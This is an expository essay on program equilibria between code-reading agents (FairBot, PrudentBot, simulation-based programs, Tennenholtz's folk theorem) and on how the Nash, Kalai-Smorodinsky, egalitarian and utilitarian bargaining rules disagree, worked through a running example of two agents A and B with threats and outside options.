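The argument does not require the two programs to have the same source code, programming language or even exactly the same axioms. FairBot's weakness is that it cooperates with a program that would have cooperated regardless, and so gets 3 when it could have had 4. Barasz and colleagues fix this with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program defects against unconditional defectors. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against a program that always cooperates.

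Real programs can't search without limit. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extended Löb's theorem to programs with limited memory and processing speed. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have since formalized the theory of such programs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Limited programs can therefore cooperate, but Duclaux and colleagues also show that mutual defection remains an equilibrium, because neither player gains by switching when both submit programs that always defect.

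Proofs are also hard to find when the other program is, say, a large neural network. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, therefore study programs that run each other instead. If each only ran the other, neither would finish, so each program cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise runs the other program and copies its action. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, set this probability at 1%. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates outright, after about a hundred on average, and every earlier program then copies that cooperation. A player who switches to constant defection gets 4 one time in a hundred and 1 otherwise, or 1.03 on average, well below the 3 from mutual cooperation.

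### Which outcomes programs can enforce

All these devices solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Tennenholtz showed that copy-checking can support many other outcomes too. His result is a folk theorem, similar to the earlier one for repeated games, and it holds for any game with finitely many players and actions. A combination of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if the players can reach it and it gives each of them at least its minimax payoff. This is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible. With two players, it equals the most that a player can guarantee itself.

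To prove this, Tennenholtz wrote a longer version of CliqueBot. Its text lists each player's part in some chosen outcome and the actions by which the others can hold any one player to its minimax payoff. If every player submits this text, each program plays its own part. If one player submits something else, the other programs punish that player, who then gets no more than the minimax payoff and would have done at least as well by conforming.

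The theorem comes with conditions. Every program must eventually stop and choose an action, which Tennenholtz ensured by using a language without loops. The programs may randomise, but only independently of one another. This second restriction matters whenever the players would like to toss a coin together, as in a game that Kalai and colleagues use:

| | Player 2 fights | Player 2 relinquishes |
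|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Player 1 relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

If a coin toss decides who relinquishes, each player expects 5. If they randomise separately, they sometimes both fight and sometimes both relinquish. Their highest equal expected payoff is then 3.125 each, when each fights with probability 5/8.

Kalai and colleagues removed the restriction for games with two players. In their scheme, each player submits a description of a lottery over outcomes, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the two descriptions match, the scheme adds the numbers, drops any whole part, and uses the remainder to draw the outcome. Neither player can rig the draw, because the remainder is uniformly random whenever one of the numbers is, whatever the other number is. If the descriptions differ, both players take their fallback actions, which can serve as punishment.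 Players may also ignore the scheme and play the original game. Under this scheme, every feasible outcome that gives each player at least its minimax payoff is an equilibrium, including outcomes that need a joint lottery.

To apply the theorem to A and B, suppose each of them either picks one of three plans, worth (0, 6), (6, 4) and (12, 0), or walks away. If both pick the same plan, they get its payoffs, and otherwise they get (0, 0). Either agent can hold the other to 0 by walking away, so both minimax payoffs are 0. Every point on the frontier gives both agents at least 0, so every point on it is an equilibrium. These include A's proposal of (9, 2) and B's proposal of (3, 5), each of which requires a joint lottery between two plans.

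Without programs, the only equilibria on the frontier were the three plans. When agreements can be enforced, every point on the frontier between them is also an equilibrium. So is every feasible outcome below the frontier, down to (0, 0), because two programs can punish departures from a wasteful plan just as they punish departures from a good one.

The change is more striking in the previous section's version, where A and B control separate resources and can use them without anyone's permission. Each agent does better by spending its resource on itself, whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is (6, 2). When the agents can submit programs, A can still guarantee itself 6 and B can still guarantee itself 2, but every outcome in the triangle with corners (6, 2), (6, 4) and (9, 2) becomes an equilibrium. The agents had nothing to argue about when they couldn't have kept to any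 agreement. Programs let them keep to many, and they disagree about which to choose, since A prefers (9, 2) and B prefers (6, 4).

### Who chooses the target

Tennenholtz's program contains the chosen outcome as a constant. Somebody has to type it in. Return to the version with three plans, and suppose that A considers submitting either a program for (9, 2) or a program for (3, 5), and so does B. Each program walks away if the other player's program has a different target. Their choice of programs then looks like this:

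| | B submits the program for (9, 2) | B submits the program for (3, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| **A submits the program for (9, 2)** | 9, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A submits the program for (3, 5)** | 0, 0 | 3, 5 |

This is the concert and film problem again, with programs in place of tickets. Perfect enforcement has not helped A and B agree on a cell. It may even make the top right cell more likely, since each program carries out its threat automatically.

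Proof-based programs don't settle which agreement is reached either. According to Barasz and colleagues, the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot turn any finite game between themselves into a coordination or bargaining game, without showing how to resolve it. Simulation-based programs also leave the choice open. Cooper and colleagues prove that their simulation-based programs can support any feasible outcome that gives every player more than its minimax payoff, if the programs share a source of randomness. Without shared randomness, no simulation-based programs can support every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem. A technical limit on what the programs can coordinate rules out the other outcomes, so there is no reason to expect the remaining ones to be fairer.

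Conitzer and Oesterheld warn that each player may follow an equilibrium that is slightly better for that player, and the combined result may be neither an equilibrium nor good. They add that program games don't address how an agent itself should reason, because the analysis is about the people who write the programs. The programmers therefore have to choose a division, and they face the same frontier. Players also don't necessarily reach a good equilibrium when one exists. In the experiments that Conitzer and Oesterheld cite, standard learning algorithms in program games ended up at mutual defection.

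Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibria still require a high degree of coordination, because there are so many of them. They compare the situation to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office with an endless supply of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. Without talking, the two would rarely choose the same contract, and Kalai and colleagues think that talking makes a match fairly likely. That seems right for people who mainly want to complete the sale. But the seller would still prefer a higher price, and the theorem doesn't determine which contract they will agree on.

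A designer could limit which contracts the office offers. Kalai and colleagues mention offering only commitments that lead to efficient outcomes, or only ones that lead to "fair" outcomes. Limiting A and B to efficient outcomes would still leave them the whole frontier to choose from. If only fair outcomes were allowed, a single point might remain, but the designer would first need a division rule to find it.

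With more than two parties, it is also unclear who will be included in the agreement. Yudkowsky relayed a puzzle from the economist Robin Hanson in which ten selfish agents divide a pie by majority vote. Six of them agree to take a sixth each. Two of the six then offer an eighth each to the four who have nothing and keep a quarter each for themselves, which leaves all six members of the new majority better off. But two of the agents with an eighth can now join the four who have nothing and return to sixths. For every division, there is another that some majority prefers. Binding contracts would end the cycle, since the first six agents to sign could hold to their deal, but the contracts don't determine which six sign first.

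### Fairness and enforcement as separate problems

Slepnev was the reader who told Yudkowsky in 2009 that self-referring programs would also work in asymmetric games, once everyone accepted a division procedure. This is true for A and B. Suppose they both accept a rule that returns (6, 4). Each submits a program that picks the plan worth (6, 4) if it finds a proof that the other program picks it too, and otherwise walks away. The five-step proof for two FairBots still works when "picks the plan" replaces "cooperates", because it doesn't depend on the agents' different payoffs.

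In 2010 Slepnev made the point more forcefully, in reply to someone who hoped that a clever proof-searching program would cooperate in every kind of game. He described an obvious way to extend such programs to games with many strategies. The program would use any accepted method of finding a fair outcome, search for a proof that the other program will do its part, and fall back on minimax if the search fails. But he argued that this only replaces one method of enforcement, copy-checking, with another. He considered fairness and enforcement independent problems, and saw no easy way to solve fairness by accident while working on enforcement.

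He also explained why the Prisoner's Dilemma gives the opposite impression. A proof-searching program has to favour one action in advance, because it needs a particular statement to try to prove. FairBot tries to prove that the other program cooperates, and with only two actions nobody disputes that choice. With a whole frontier of outcomes, each programmer must decide which one their program will try to prove, and A's and B's programmers have reasons to decide differently. Slepnev later proposed his own ways to divide the gains.

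Enforcing an agreement and choosing one are separate problems, in that solving one doesn't solve the other. But what each agent can enforce, and what it can do alone, determine which outcomes a division rule can choose from. This is why the three plans left the whole frontier open, while the separate resources left only the stretch from (6, 4) to (9, 2).

### The program that returns 9

Even a very good maximiser can need a division rule. In the same discussion, Slepnev gave an example in which it is not enough to read the other program, work out what it will do, and choose the best response.

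Two programs read each other's code, and each names a whole number. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars its program named. Otherwise, neither receives anything. The program under discussion was supposed to make the best response to any program that plays a fixed action. When it met a copy of itself in a symmetric game, it was also supposed to reach the best outcome in which both act alike. Against a copy, it names 5, and each player gets $5.

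Now suppose one player replaces its copy with a program that only returns 9. The maximiser reads the code and determines that the other program will name 9 whatever it does. Naming 5 would bring the total to 14 and leave the maximiser with nothing, so it names 1 and gets $1. The player who switched gets $9 instead of $5. Two copies of the maximiser are therefore not an equilibrium, unlike two CliqueBots in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The maximiser is exploitable, meaning that others can profit by offering it less than it treats as fair.

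It is easy to write programs that resist this treatment. One such program names 5 if it can prove that the other program will name 5 or less, and otherwise names 10. Two copies of it get $5 each, by the same reasoning as for FairBots. Against "return 9" it names 10 and both players get nothing, so nobody gains by submitting "return 9". But the programmer chose the 5. If one program instead names 3 when it can prove that the other will name 7 or less, and the other names 7 when it can prove that the first will name 3 or less, these two programs are also an equilibrium. Responding as well as possible to each opponent doesn't determine which figure to use, and a program without a figure ends up taking whatever a less flexible opponent leaves.

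The other participant in the discussion did not think the example was decisive. In a tournament where people submit programs, it is clearly valuable for a program to be an equilibrium against itself. But when an agent comes across "return 9" somewhere in the world, the right response depends on how the program got there.

Suppose somebody left the program there after working out that the agent would give in. The agent's disposition to give in is then part of the reason the program exists. An agent that reasons about the whole situation, as in updateless decision theory, would find that being disposed to give in leaves it worse off, because an agent known to refuse would not have met the program at all. But if nobody had the agent in mind, refusing neither changes the program nor deters anyone from doing the same again. The agent gets $0 instead of $1. By giving in, the agent is in this case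 adapting to fixed circumstances rather than surrendering.

The participant admitted they could not formalise this argument and were less sure about the second case than the first. The distinction seems sound, but an agent needs more than the ability to read code to apply it. The agent also has to know why the author wrote the code, because the text "return 9" is the same whether or not the author anticipated the reader. If the agent wrongly suspects a calculated demand, it loses a dollar, and if it fails to recognise one, it gives the next programmer a reason to submit 9.

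## Rules for dividing the gains, and why they disagree

The program that names 5 can resist "return 9" because its programmer chose 5 in advance. Almost everyone would choose the same number in a symmetric game, but A and B have no obvious midpoint, so they need a division rule.

Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, describes two uses for a rule for dividing gains. Nash meant his rule to predict what rational bargainers will agree on. An arbitrator could instead use a rule to recommend a fair agreement, and a rule might do one of these jobs well and the other badly. In both cases, economists usually defend a rule by listing axioms, which are properties that any good rule should have, and proving which rules satisfy all of them.

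### Four rules, four outcomes

Nash's rule maximises the product of the agents' gains. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) changed one of his axioms and derived a rule that gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could have gained. For two agents, the philosopher David Gauthier's later rule gives the same division. The egalitarian rule, from Kalai's *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977), gives both agents equal gains. The utilitarian rule, an old principle of Edgeworth's, maximises the total gain.

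Let *x* and *y* be what A and B gain over the disagreement point, and let *X* and *Y* be the most each could gain from any agreement that leaves the other no worse off than with no agreement. Here, *X* is 12 and *Y* is 6.

| Rule | Outcome it selects | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Largest *x* + *y* | (12, 0) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Largest gains with *x*/*X* = *y*/*Y* | (6.86, 3.43) |
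| Nash | Largest *xy* | (6, 4) |
| Egalitarian | Largest gains with *x* = *y* | (4.5, 4.5) |

The payoffs at the three corners of the frontier add up to 6, 10 and 12, so the utilitarian rule gives everything to A. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives A twice as much as B because A's maximum gain is twice B's, and each receives 4/7 of its maximum. The product of the gains is 24 at (6, 4), compared with about 23.5 at the Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome and 20.25 at (4.5, 4.5).

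A prefers the rules in the order the table lists them, and B prefers the reverse order. Each rule is simple and based on a respectable idea.

The rules can disagree even in a simple game. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes one in which two players want to attend the same concert. Attending Bach together is worth 4 to the first player and 1 to the second, attending Stravinsky together is worth 2 to each, and going to different concerts is worth nothing to either. The utilitarian rule selects Bach, and the egalitarian rule selects Stravinsky. Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule both select a coin toss between the two, which is worth 3 to the first player and 1.5 to the second on average.

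### How Nash arrived at the product

One way to understand the rule of maximizing the product of two agents' utilities is through percentages. A small change raises the product if it increases one agent's gain by a larger percentage than it reduces the other's. At (6, 4), if A gave up 1% of its gain, B's gain would rise by only 0.5%, and if B gave up 1%, A's would rise by exactly 1%, so neither change improves the product.

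Nash illustrated the rule with Bill and Jack, who can swap small possessions but have no money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Nash made up a scale of value for each of them, on which Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. The two scales can't be compared, so these numbers don't show that Bill did better. If the two could also use money, and each valued every extra dollar as much as the last, Nash's rule would give them the same money profit.

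Nash derived the product from four axioms:

1. **Pareto optimality.** The outcome is on the Pareto frontier.
2. **Symmetry.** If swapping the two agents' payoffs leaves the problem unchanged, they gain equally.
3. **Scale invariance.** Changing the zero or the unit of either agent's utility doesn't change the agreement itself.
4. **Contraction independence.** If some outcomes become unavailable but the selected one is still feasible, the rule still selects it.

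Most economists call the last axiom independence of irrelevant alternatives. Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, prefers the neutral name because using the common one means assuming that the lost alternatives were irrelevant.

The proof that only one rule satisfies all four is short, and A and B's frontier is enough to show how it works.

1. Measure A's payoffs in units of 6 and B's in units of 4, so that (6, 4) becomes (1, 1). The frontier now joins (0, 1.5), (1, 1) and (2, 0).
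2. No feasible pair of payoffs adds up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery giving it a small probability and (1, 1) the rest would have a product above 1, and (1, 1) wouldn't have the largest product after all.
3. The whole feasible set therefore fits inside a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). If every outcome in the triangle were available, the problem would be symmetric, and the first two axioms would require (1, 1).
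4. Now take away the outcomes that A and B can't really reach. The outcome (1, 1) is still there, so contraction independence requires it again.
5. By scale invariance, the answer in the original units is (6, 4).

The same steps work for any two-agent problem, since we can always choose units that turn the outcome with the largest product into (1, 1).

This proof relies heavily on symmetry. Kıbrıs notes that without it, the other axioms also allow rules that maximise *x*^*p* × *y*^(1 − *p*), where *p* is a number between 0 and 1 that represents A's bargaining power. With *p* = 3/4, the outcome is A's old proposal of (9, 2), and with *p* = 1/6 it is B's proposal of (3, 5). Every frontier point that gives both agents something is the outcome for some value of *p*.

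Usher (2010), in *Three Papers on Bargaining*, makes the related complaint that Nash extended the idea behind an equal split from money to utility without justifying it. When two people divide a sum of money and each values every dollar equally, the symmetry axiom by itself is practically enough to give an equal split. Someone who rejects that split can also reject the Nash shares in more complicated cases.

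### Measuring B's utility in different units

Suppose we multiply all of B's utilities by 4, which again changes none of B's choices. The frontier now joins (0, 24), (6, 16) and (12, 0). After applying the rules, we can convert the results back to B's original units:

| Rule | Before | After, in the original units |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | (12, 0) | (0, 6) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (6.86, 3.43) | (6.86, 3.43) |
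| Nash | (6, 4) | (6, 4) |
| Egalitarian | (4.5, 4.5) | (8.73, 2.18) |

The utilitarian outcome moves from A's favourite to B's favourite, because each of B's improvements now adds four times as much to the total. The egalitarian outcome moves in A's favour, because B needs only a quarter of its former gain to reach any given number. A used to like the utilitarian rule best and the egalitarian rule least, but that order is now reversed.

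If utilities only represent choices, the change of scale changes nothing about B, so it should not change the agreement. To defend the utilitarian or egalitarian rule, we have to say that one scale is right and the other wrong. That is a claim about how much a unit of B's utility matters compared with a unit of A's, and B's choices cannot establish it. Kalai's more general proportional rules make this comparison explicit by fixing a ratio between the gains. With a ratio of 3 to 2, the outcome is (6, 4).

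Some comparisons of welfare between people do seem meaningful. Nearly everyone would agree that torture is worse for one person than a speck of dust in the eye is for another. A defender of scale invariance can reply that this compares suffering, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility measures only what people would choose. That is correct, but then an arbitrator who cares about suffering should probably look at more than utility.

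Some economists have tried to find a common unit. Argenziano and Gilboa (2016) use Edgeworth's idea of the just noticeable difference, the smallest difference a person can perceive. Because human perception has limited and measurable accuracy, choices contain more information than the textbook theory uses. They count each just noticeable difference as one unit for everybody, which leads to a weighted utilitarian rule. The unit may well be measurable, but it is less clear why it should have the same moral value for everyone. A wine taster can distinguish fifty wines that taste alike to a friend, but that doesn't mean the taster should get most of the wine.

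*Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) instead uses a method that Oesterheld also considered, which rescales everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 before adding them. With payoffs from 0 to 12 for A and from 0 to 6 for B, the three corners have totals of 1, 1.17 and 1, so the method selects (6, 4). Multiplying B's utilities by 4 no longer changes the result. However, comparisons now depend on the whole range of outcomes. Dhillon and Mertens accept this, arguing that if preferences are our only evidence, we can tell how strongly someone prefers one option to another only by comparing both with further options, so we must give up independence of irrelevant alternatives.

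Rachmilevitch mentions a result, which follows from work by Lloyd Shapley, that the Nash outcome always lies between the egalitarian and utilitarian ones when there are two agents. In the example it does so on either scale. If we multiply B's utilities by 1.5, the Nash outcome of (6, 4) gives both agents 6 and ties for the highest total. So there is a scale on which someone who wants equal gains and someone who wants the greatest total can both accept the Nash outcome, though this is no reason to think that it is the true scale.

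### Paying for caution

The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* argues that Nash's rule compares people, even though scale invariance is supposed to prevent this. The split depends on how much Jack values a second slice of cake relative to the first, and on whether that ratio is higher or lower for Jill. Jack's share changes if we replace Jill with someone who also prefers more cake to less but feels differently about gambling for it.

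In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a country that wants to join negotiate a tariff *t* between 0 and 1. Both get a utility of 0 if they fail to agree. If the Union's utility is 1 − *t* and the country's is *t*, all the symmetric rules above that select a single outcome agree on a tariff of 1/2. If the country is instead averse to risk, so that its utility is the square root of *t*, it still prefers a higher tariff, but Nash's rule gives it only 1/3 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule about 0.38.

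A rule that gives the more fearful side a smaller share is plausible as a prediction, since a country that dreads failure may well settle for less, but it is hard to defend as a principle of fairness. The agreement involves no risk once both sides have signed it, and timid people don't obviously deserve smaller shares.

Ignoring attitudes to risk altogether doesn't work either. We could require the agreement to depend only on how each agent ranks the outcomes. But Kıbrıs cites a theorem by Shapley that, with two agents and infinitely many outcomes, only three kinds of rule meet this requirement: one agent always gets everything it can, the other always does, or there is never a deal. So any other rule needs some information about the strength of the agents' preferences. Nash took this information from their preferences over lotteries, because he had used those to define their utilities.

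### Independence against monotonicity

Even if A and B agree not to compare their utilities, they still have to choose between Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky. Both rules satisfy Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance, but they differ on how the division should respond when the feasible set changes.

Nash defended contraction independence by arguing that if two people would agree on a certain bargain from a large set, they should also be willing to agree to rule out every bargain outside a smaller set that contains it. They would then be in the same position as two people who only ever had the smaller set, so both pairs should reach the same bargain.

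This is a reasonable argument, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule shows what can happen without the axiom. Suppose that A and B first exclude any agreement that gives A more than 9, since neither expects to end up with one. The frontier now stops at (9, 2), and A's maximum gain falls from 12 to 9. The Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome moves from (6.86, 3.43) to (6, 4), even though the old outcome is still available. To keep the old outcome, A has to insist that (12, 0) is a serious possibility, so a dispute over which options to consider is also a dispute over shares.

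According to Thomson, quoted in *Independence and Implementation* (2011), Nash's main answer to his critics is that in practice people often don't know exactly which agreements are possible, and a proposed compromise competes only with fairly similar ones. *Multiple-issue bargaining and axiomatic solutions* gives another argument for Nash's rule. Suppose the parties either negotiate several issues together or settle them one at a time, carrying out nothing until they have settled everything. If the order shouldn't affect the result, and a few other conditions hold, only Nash's rule satisfies these requirements.

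The objection is that contraction independence treats too many options as irrelevant. In the original units, the imaginary triangle in Nash's proof has corners (0, 0), (12, 0) and (0, 8). To get from the triangle to A and B's actual feasible set, we remove only outcomes that give B more than 4 and A less than 6. B loses its best options and A loses nothing it would prefer to (6, 4), but Nash's rule selects (6, 4) both times. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, B's payoff would fall from 4 in the triangle to 3.43 on the actual frontier. Thomson describes this kind of case as a convincing reason to doubt the axiom and reports that Nash himself had misgivings about it.

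Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced it with individual monotonicity, which requires that an agent not end up with less when new outcomes become available and the other agent's maximum gain stays the same. Nash's rule violates this. Suppose someone discovers a fourth plan, worth (12, 3). The frontier now runs straight from (0, 6) to (12, 3), so for any positive payoff to A, B can get more than before. Yet Nash's rule now selects (12, 3), which has the largest product, and B's payoff falls from 4 to 3. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would select (8, 4), and both agents would gain from the discovery.

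With this axiom in place of Nash's, the proof runs in the opposite direction, from a smaller set to a larger one. It starts with a frontier that joins (0, 6), (6.86, 3.43) and (12, 0). This frontier is symmetric when A's payoffs are measured in units of 12 and B's in units of 6, so the other axioms require (6.86, 3.43). Adding the plan worth (6, 4) changes neither agent's maximum, so the new axiom allows neither to get less than before. No other feasible outcome gives both agents at least as much, so the solution is still (6.86, 3.43).

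The two axioms conflict less than their names suggest. The Kalai-Smorodinsky result also stays the same when unselected outcomes are removed, provided that each agent's maximum gain doesn't change. Supporters of the two axioms disagree about whether an agent that could have gained more has a claim to a larger share. An agent's maximum gain seems to matter if the agent gave up a real opportunity in order to cooperate, but much less if it comes from an outcome like (12, 0), which B has no reason to accept.

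### The price of never losing from progress

Individual monotonicity still allows an agent to lose when the other's prospects improve. Suppose the new plan is worth (24, 0) instead. The agents can reach (12, 3) by tossing a coin between it and (0, 6), so again B could have more at every positive payoff to A. But A's maximum has doubled, and B's payoff under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule falls from 3.43 to 3. Stastny and colleagues list this rule as one under which higher payoffs never make anyone worse off, but that holds only for the weaker kinds of monotonicity.

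Strong monotonicity rules out all such losses by requiring that nobody gets less when the feasible set grows. The best argument for it is that if B expects to lose from a discovery, B has a reason to hide it or to stop looking. Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, proved for games with any number of players that a monotonicity condition of this sort is necessary and sufficient for full cooperation among players who each maximise their own utility. This counts strongly in its favour wherever the parties themselves create the options they will later divide.

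But only the egalitarian rule satisfies strong monotonicity together with symmetry, a weak form of Pareto optimality, and the requirement that the zero of each scale not matter. Using that rule again requires comparing different agents' units, which is a problem.

The egalitarian rule can also be wasteful. Suppose A can get at most 3 and B at most 5, and neither limit depends on what the other gets. The rule gives each of them 3, although B could get 2 more without reducing A's gain. Giving B those 2 units, and so selecting (3, 5), would violate strong monotonicity, because if a plan worth (4, 4) then became available, the rule would equalize the gains at 4 and B would drop from 5 to 4.

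For two agents, the rules compare as follows:

| | Utilitarian | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Nash | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak form only |
| Symmetry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scale invariance | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Contraction independence | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Individual monotonicity | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Strong monotonicity | No | No | No | Yes |

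Another defect of the utilitarian rule is that it ignores the disagreement point, so it can leave an agent worse off than without a deal. When A and B control separate resources, B can get 2 alone, but the rule would still select (12, 0).

How often failures of monotonicity matter depends on what the parties are dividing. *Monotonicity properties of bargaining solutions when applied to economics* (1988) finds that when two people divide a single good, neither loses when the supply increases under Nash's rule or the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. This result doesn't hold in general for several goods, and most of the cooperation studied in this literature involves people who want different things.

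### Need, desert and what utility leaves out

All four rules depend only on the feasible payoffs and, except for the utilitarian rule, the disagreement point. If these are the same in two negotiations, each rule gives the same payoffs in both, even if one negotiation is about toys and the other is about medicine. Economists call this property welfarism, a confusing name because the payoffs may be a poor measure of anyone's welfare.

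Suppose a poor person with £1,000 and a rich person with £10,000 can share another £10,000 if they agree how. Each has a utility equal to the logarithm of their wealth, so doubling either person's money adds the same amount of utility. The rules divide the £10,000 roughly like this:

| Rule | Poor person | Rich person |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | £9,500 | £500 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | £4,040 | £5,960 |
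| Nash | £3,870 | £6,130 |
| Egalitarian | £910 | £9,090 |

The egalitarian rule is the worst of the four for the poor person. It equalises gains in utility, and a small sum raises a poor person's utility as much as a large sum raises a rich person's. Each person ends up with about 1.9 times what they had. Usher writes that Nash's rule gives the larger share to the poorer of two people who have the same concave utility function, one where each extra pound adds less than the last. But with logarithmic utility, which is concave, the rule gives the larger share to the richer person.

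Only the utilitarian rule responds to need here, and only because we assumed that a unit of utility means the same for both people. Even then, utility may not measure how well someone's life is going. According to *Fair Utilitarianism*, Amartya Sen and John Weymark argued that we would need separate reasons to treat utilities derived from choices between lotteries as levels of well-being, though several recent writers have defended treating them this way. If Sen and Weymark are right, a sick person and a healthy person might have identical utilities for money but very different needs for it.

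Sen also gave the example of workers who accept terrible wages because the alternative is starvation. The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all divide the gains over that alternative, the disagreement point, regardless of whether it was fair to begin with.

Fairness can also depend on considerations other than welfare, such as who found or owns what is being divided. The Institute for New Economic Thinking repeats an example about two people with the same utilities on holiday in Greece. One finds $100, but only the other has the passport needed to change it into euros. Nash's rule splits the money equally, but both might well think the finder deserves more. Usher points out that an equal split is fair only when what is being divided belongs to both parties. Otherwise, you could claim a third of your neighbour's land, offer to split the difference, and get a sixth.

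Some of these considerations could go into the theory as unequal weights or a different disagreement point. But the axioms don't determine those adjustments, and the parties would have to agree on them first.

### Choosing a principle by its results

Axioms do narrow the dispute. If A and B accept Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance, and only have to choose between contraction independence and individual monotonicity, they are left with two outcomes, (6, 4) and (6.86, 3.43). These differ by less than one unit for each agent, whereas the original frontier allowed A anything from 0 to 12.

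But to get that far, they must accept the other axioms, and the theorems that connect axioms to rules also let each agent calculate how much each axiom is worth to it. A would do better with individual monotonicity, and B with contraction independence. B would do better still by rejecting scale invariance and demanding equal gains. A could then agree that utilities are comparable and demand the greatest total. If someone persuaded them that B's utilities should be four times as large, A would do better with equal gains and B with the greatest total. Both could make these arguments sincerely, since people are usually quicker to find flaws in a principle that puts them at a disadvantage.

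Stastny and colleagues hope that impartial principles can at least exclude unreasonable demands. In their example, two possible agreements are worth (15, 10) and (1, 11), and they argue that no impartial measure of welfare would favour the second. They are right on those scales. But if we measure the first player's payoffs in units of 15, the agreements are worth (1, 10) and (0.07, 11), and the second has a slightly higher utilitarian total. The Nash product favours the first agreement on any scale, by 150 to 11 on the original ones. So impartial principles can exclude such demands only if the players have already agreed to compare their utilities in a certain way, or not to compare them.

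Researchers keep proposing new rules. *Social Choice Rules with Responsibility for Individual Skills* (2025) gives axioms for a class of rules that combine rewarding ability, maximizing the total and promoting equality. This class is closely related to the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. Such mixtures may match people's sense of fairness better than any single principle, but they also give each side more principles to choose from.

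Agents could avoid some of this by choosing a rule before they know which problem they will face. Suppose A and B are equally likely to face their present frontier or its mirror image, in which B can get up to 12 and A at most 6. Averaged over the two cases, each expects 4.5 from the egalitarian rule, 5 from Nash's, 5.14 from Kalai-Smorodinsky and 6 from the utilitarian rule. Both would therefore choose the utilitarian rule, and they could do so without comparing their utilities, because each averages only its own. But the utilitarian rule gives B nothing on the present frontier, so once B knew it faced that frontier, it would have strong reason to argue for the egalitarian rule unless it had already committed itself.

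## Outside options, threats and false reports

Suppose that A and B have both committed to Nash's rule. The rule still needs a disagreement point and a feasible set, and each agent gains if it can change these in its own favour. It can improve its own fallback, worsen the other agent's, bring in new partners or misstate what it wants.

### Moving the disagreement point

Suppose A finds a sponsor who will give it 3 for as long as it has no agreement with B. The disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (3, 0), and the frontier stays where it was. Nash's rule now maximises (*x* − 3)*y*, where *x* is A's payoff and *y* is B's. On the frontier between (6, 4) and (12, 0), *y* is 8 − 2*x*/3, so the product is largest when *x* is 7.5. The outcome moves from (6, 4) to (7.5, 3), so A gains 1.5 from the sponsor's offer even though it reaches an agreement with B and never collects the 3.

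A gains even more if it can make disagreement worse for B. If B would lose 3 without a deal, the disagreement point is (0, −3) and the Nash outcome is (8.25, 2.5). Changing to another rule doesn't help B much. With the disagreement point at (3, 0), the Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome moves from (6.86, 3.43) to (7.91, 2.73), and the egalitarian one from (4.5, 4.5) to (6.6, 3.6). Only the utilitarian outcome is unchanged, because it doesn't depend on the disagreement point.

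A's share also depends on the kind of fallback it has. Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, distinguish what a party gets while nothing is agreed from what it gets by leaving for good. They credit a 1989 experimental study by Binmore, Shaked and Sutton with the argument that a threat to leave is credible only if leaving pays better than the deal on offer. If A can get 3 only by leaving permanently, B can ignore the threat, since (6, 4) already gives A twice as much. If leaving would give A 7, B would only have to match it, which leads to (7, 3.33). If A instead received the 7 throughout the dispute, Nash's rule would give (9.5, 1.67). A therefore has a reason to claim that it already benefits from any alternative during the dispute, and B has a reason to claim that A could benefit only by leaving and would never do so.

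A single disagreement point also leaves out how the parties would fare in a fight over smaller stakes. *Endogenous bargaining power*, by Esteban and Sákovics, gives the example of two siblings who inherit ten euros. A lawsuit would waste seven and leave the stronger sibling with two euros and the weaker with one. Nash's rule divides the seven euros they save by settling equally, so they get 5.5 and 4.5. Esteban and Sákovics argue that the stronger sibling would also do better in a fight over those seven. If the siblings first guarantee each other two euros and one, a lawsuit over the remainder might again yield two and one, so they can guarantee those amounts too. Repeating this argument gives them 6.67 and 3.33, even though the forecast of the original lawsuit is the same as in Nash's calculation.

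### Choosing threats before dividing the gains

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended his theory to situations where the parties can choose what to threaten. He had outlined the approach in a 1950 paper of the same title, where he derived the solution both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation.

Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, describe Nash's model as having two stages. Each player first declares a threat, which it will carry out if negotiations fail. The two threats determine the disagreement point. The players then choose an efficient outcome and share what they gain over that point.

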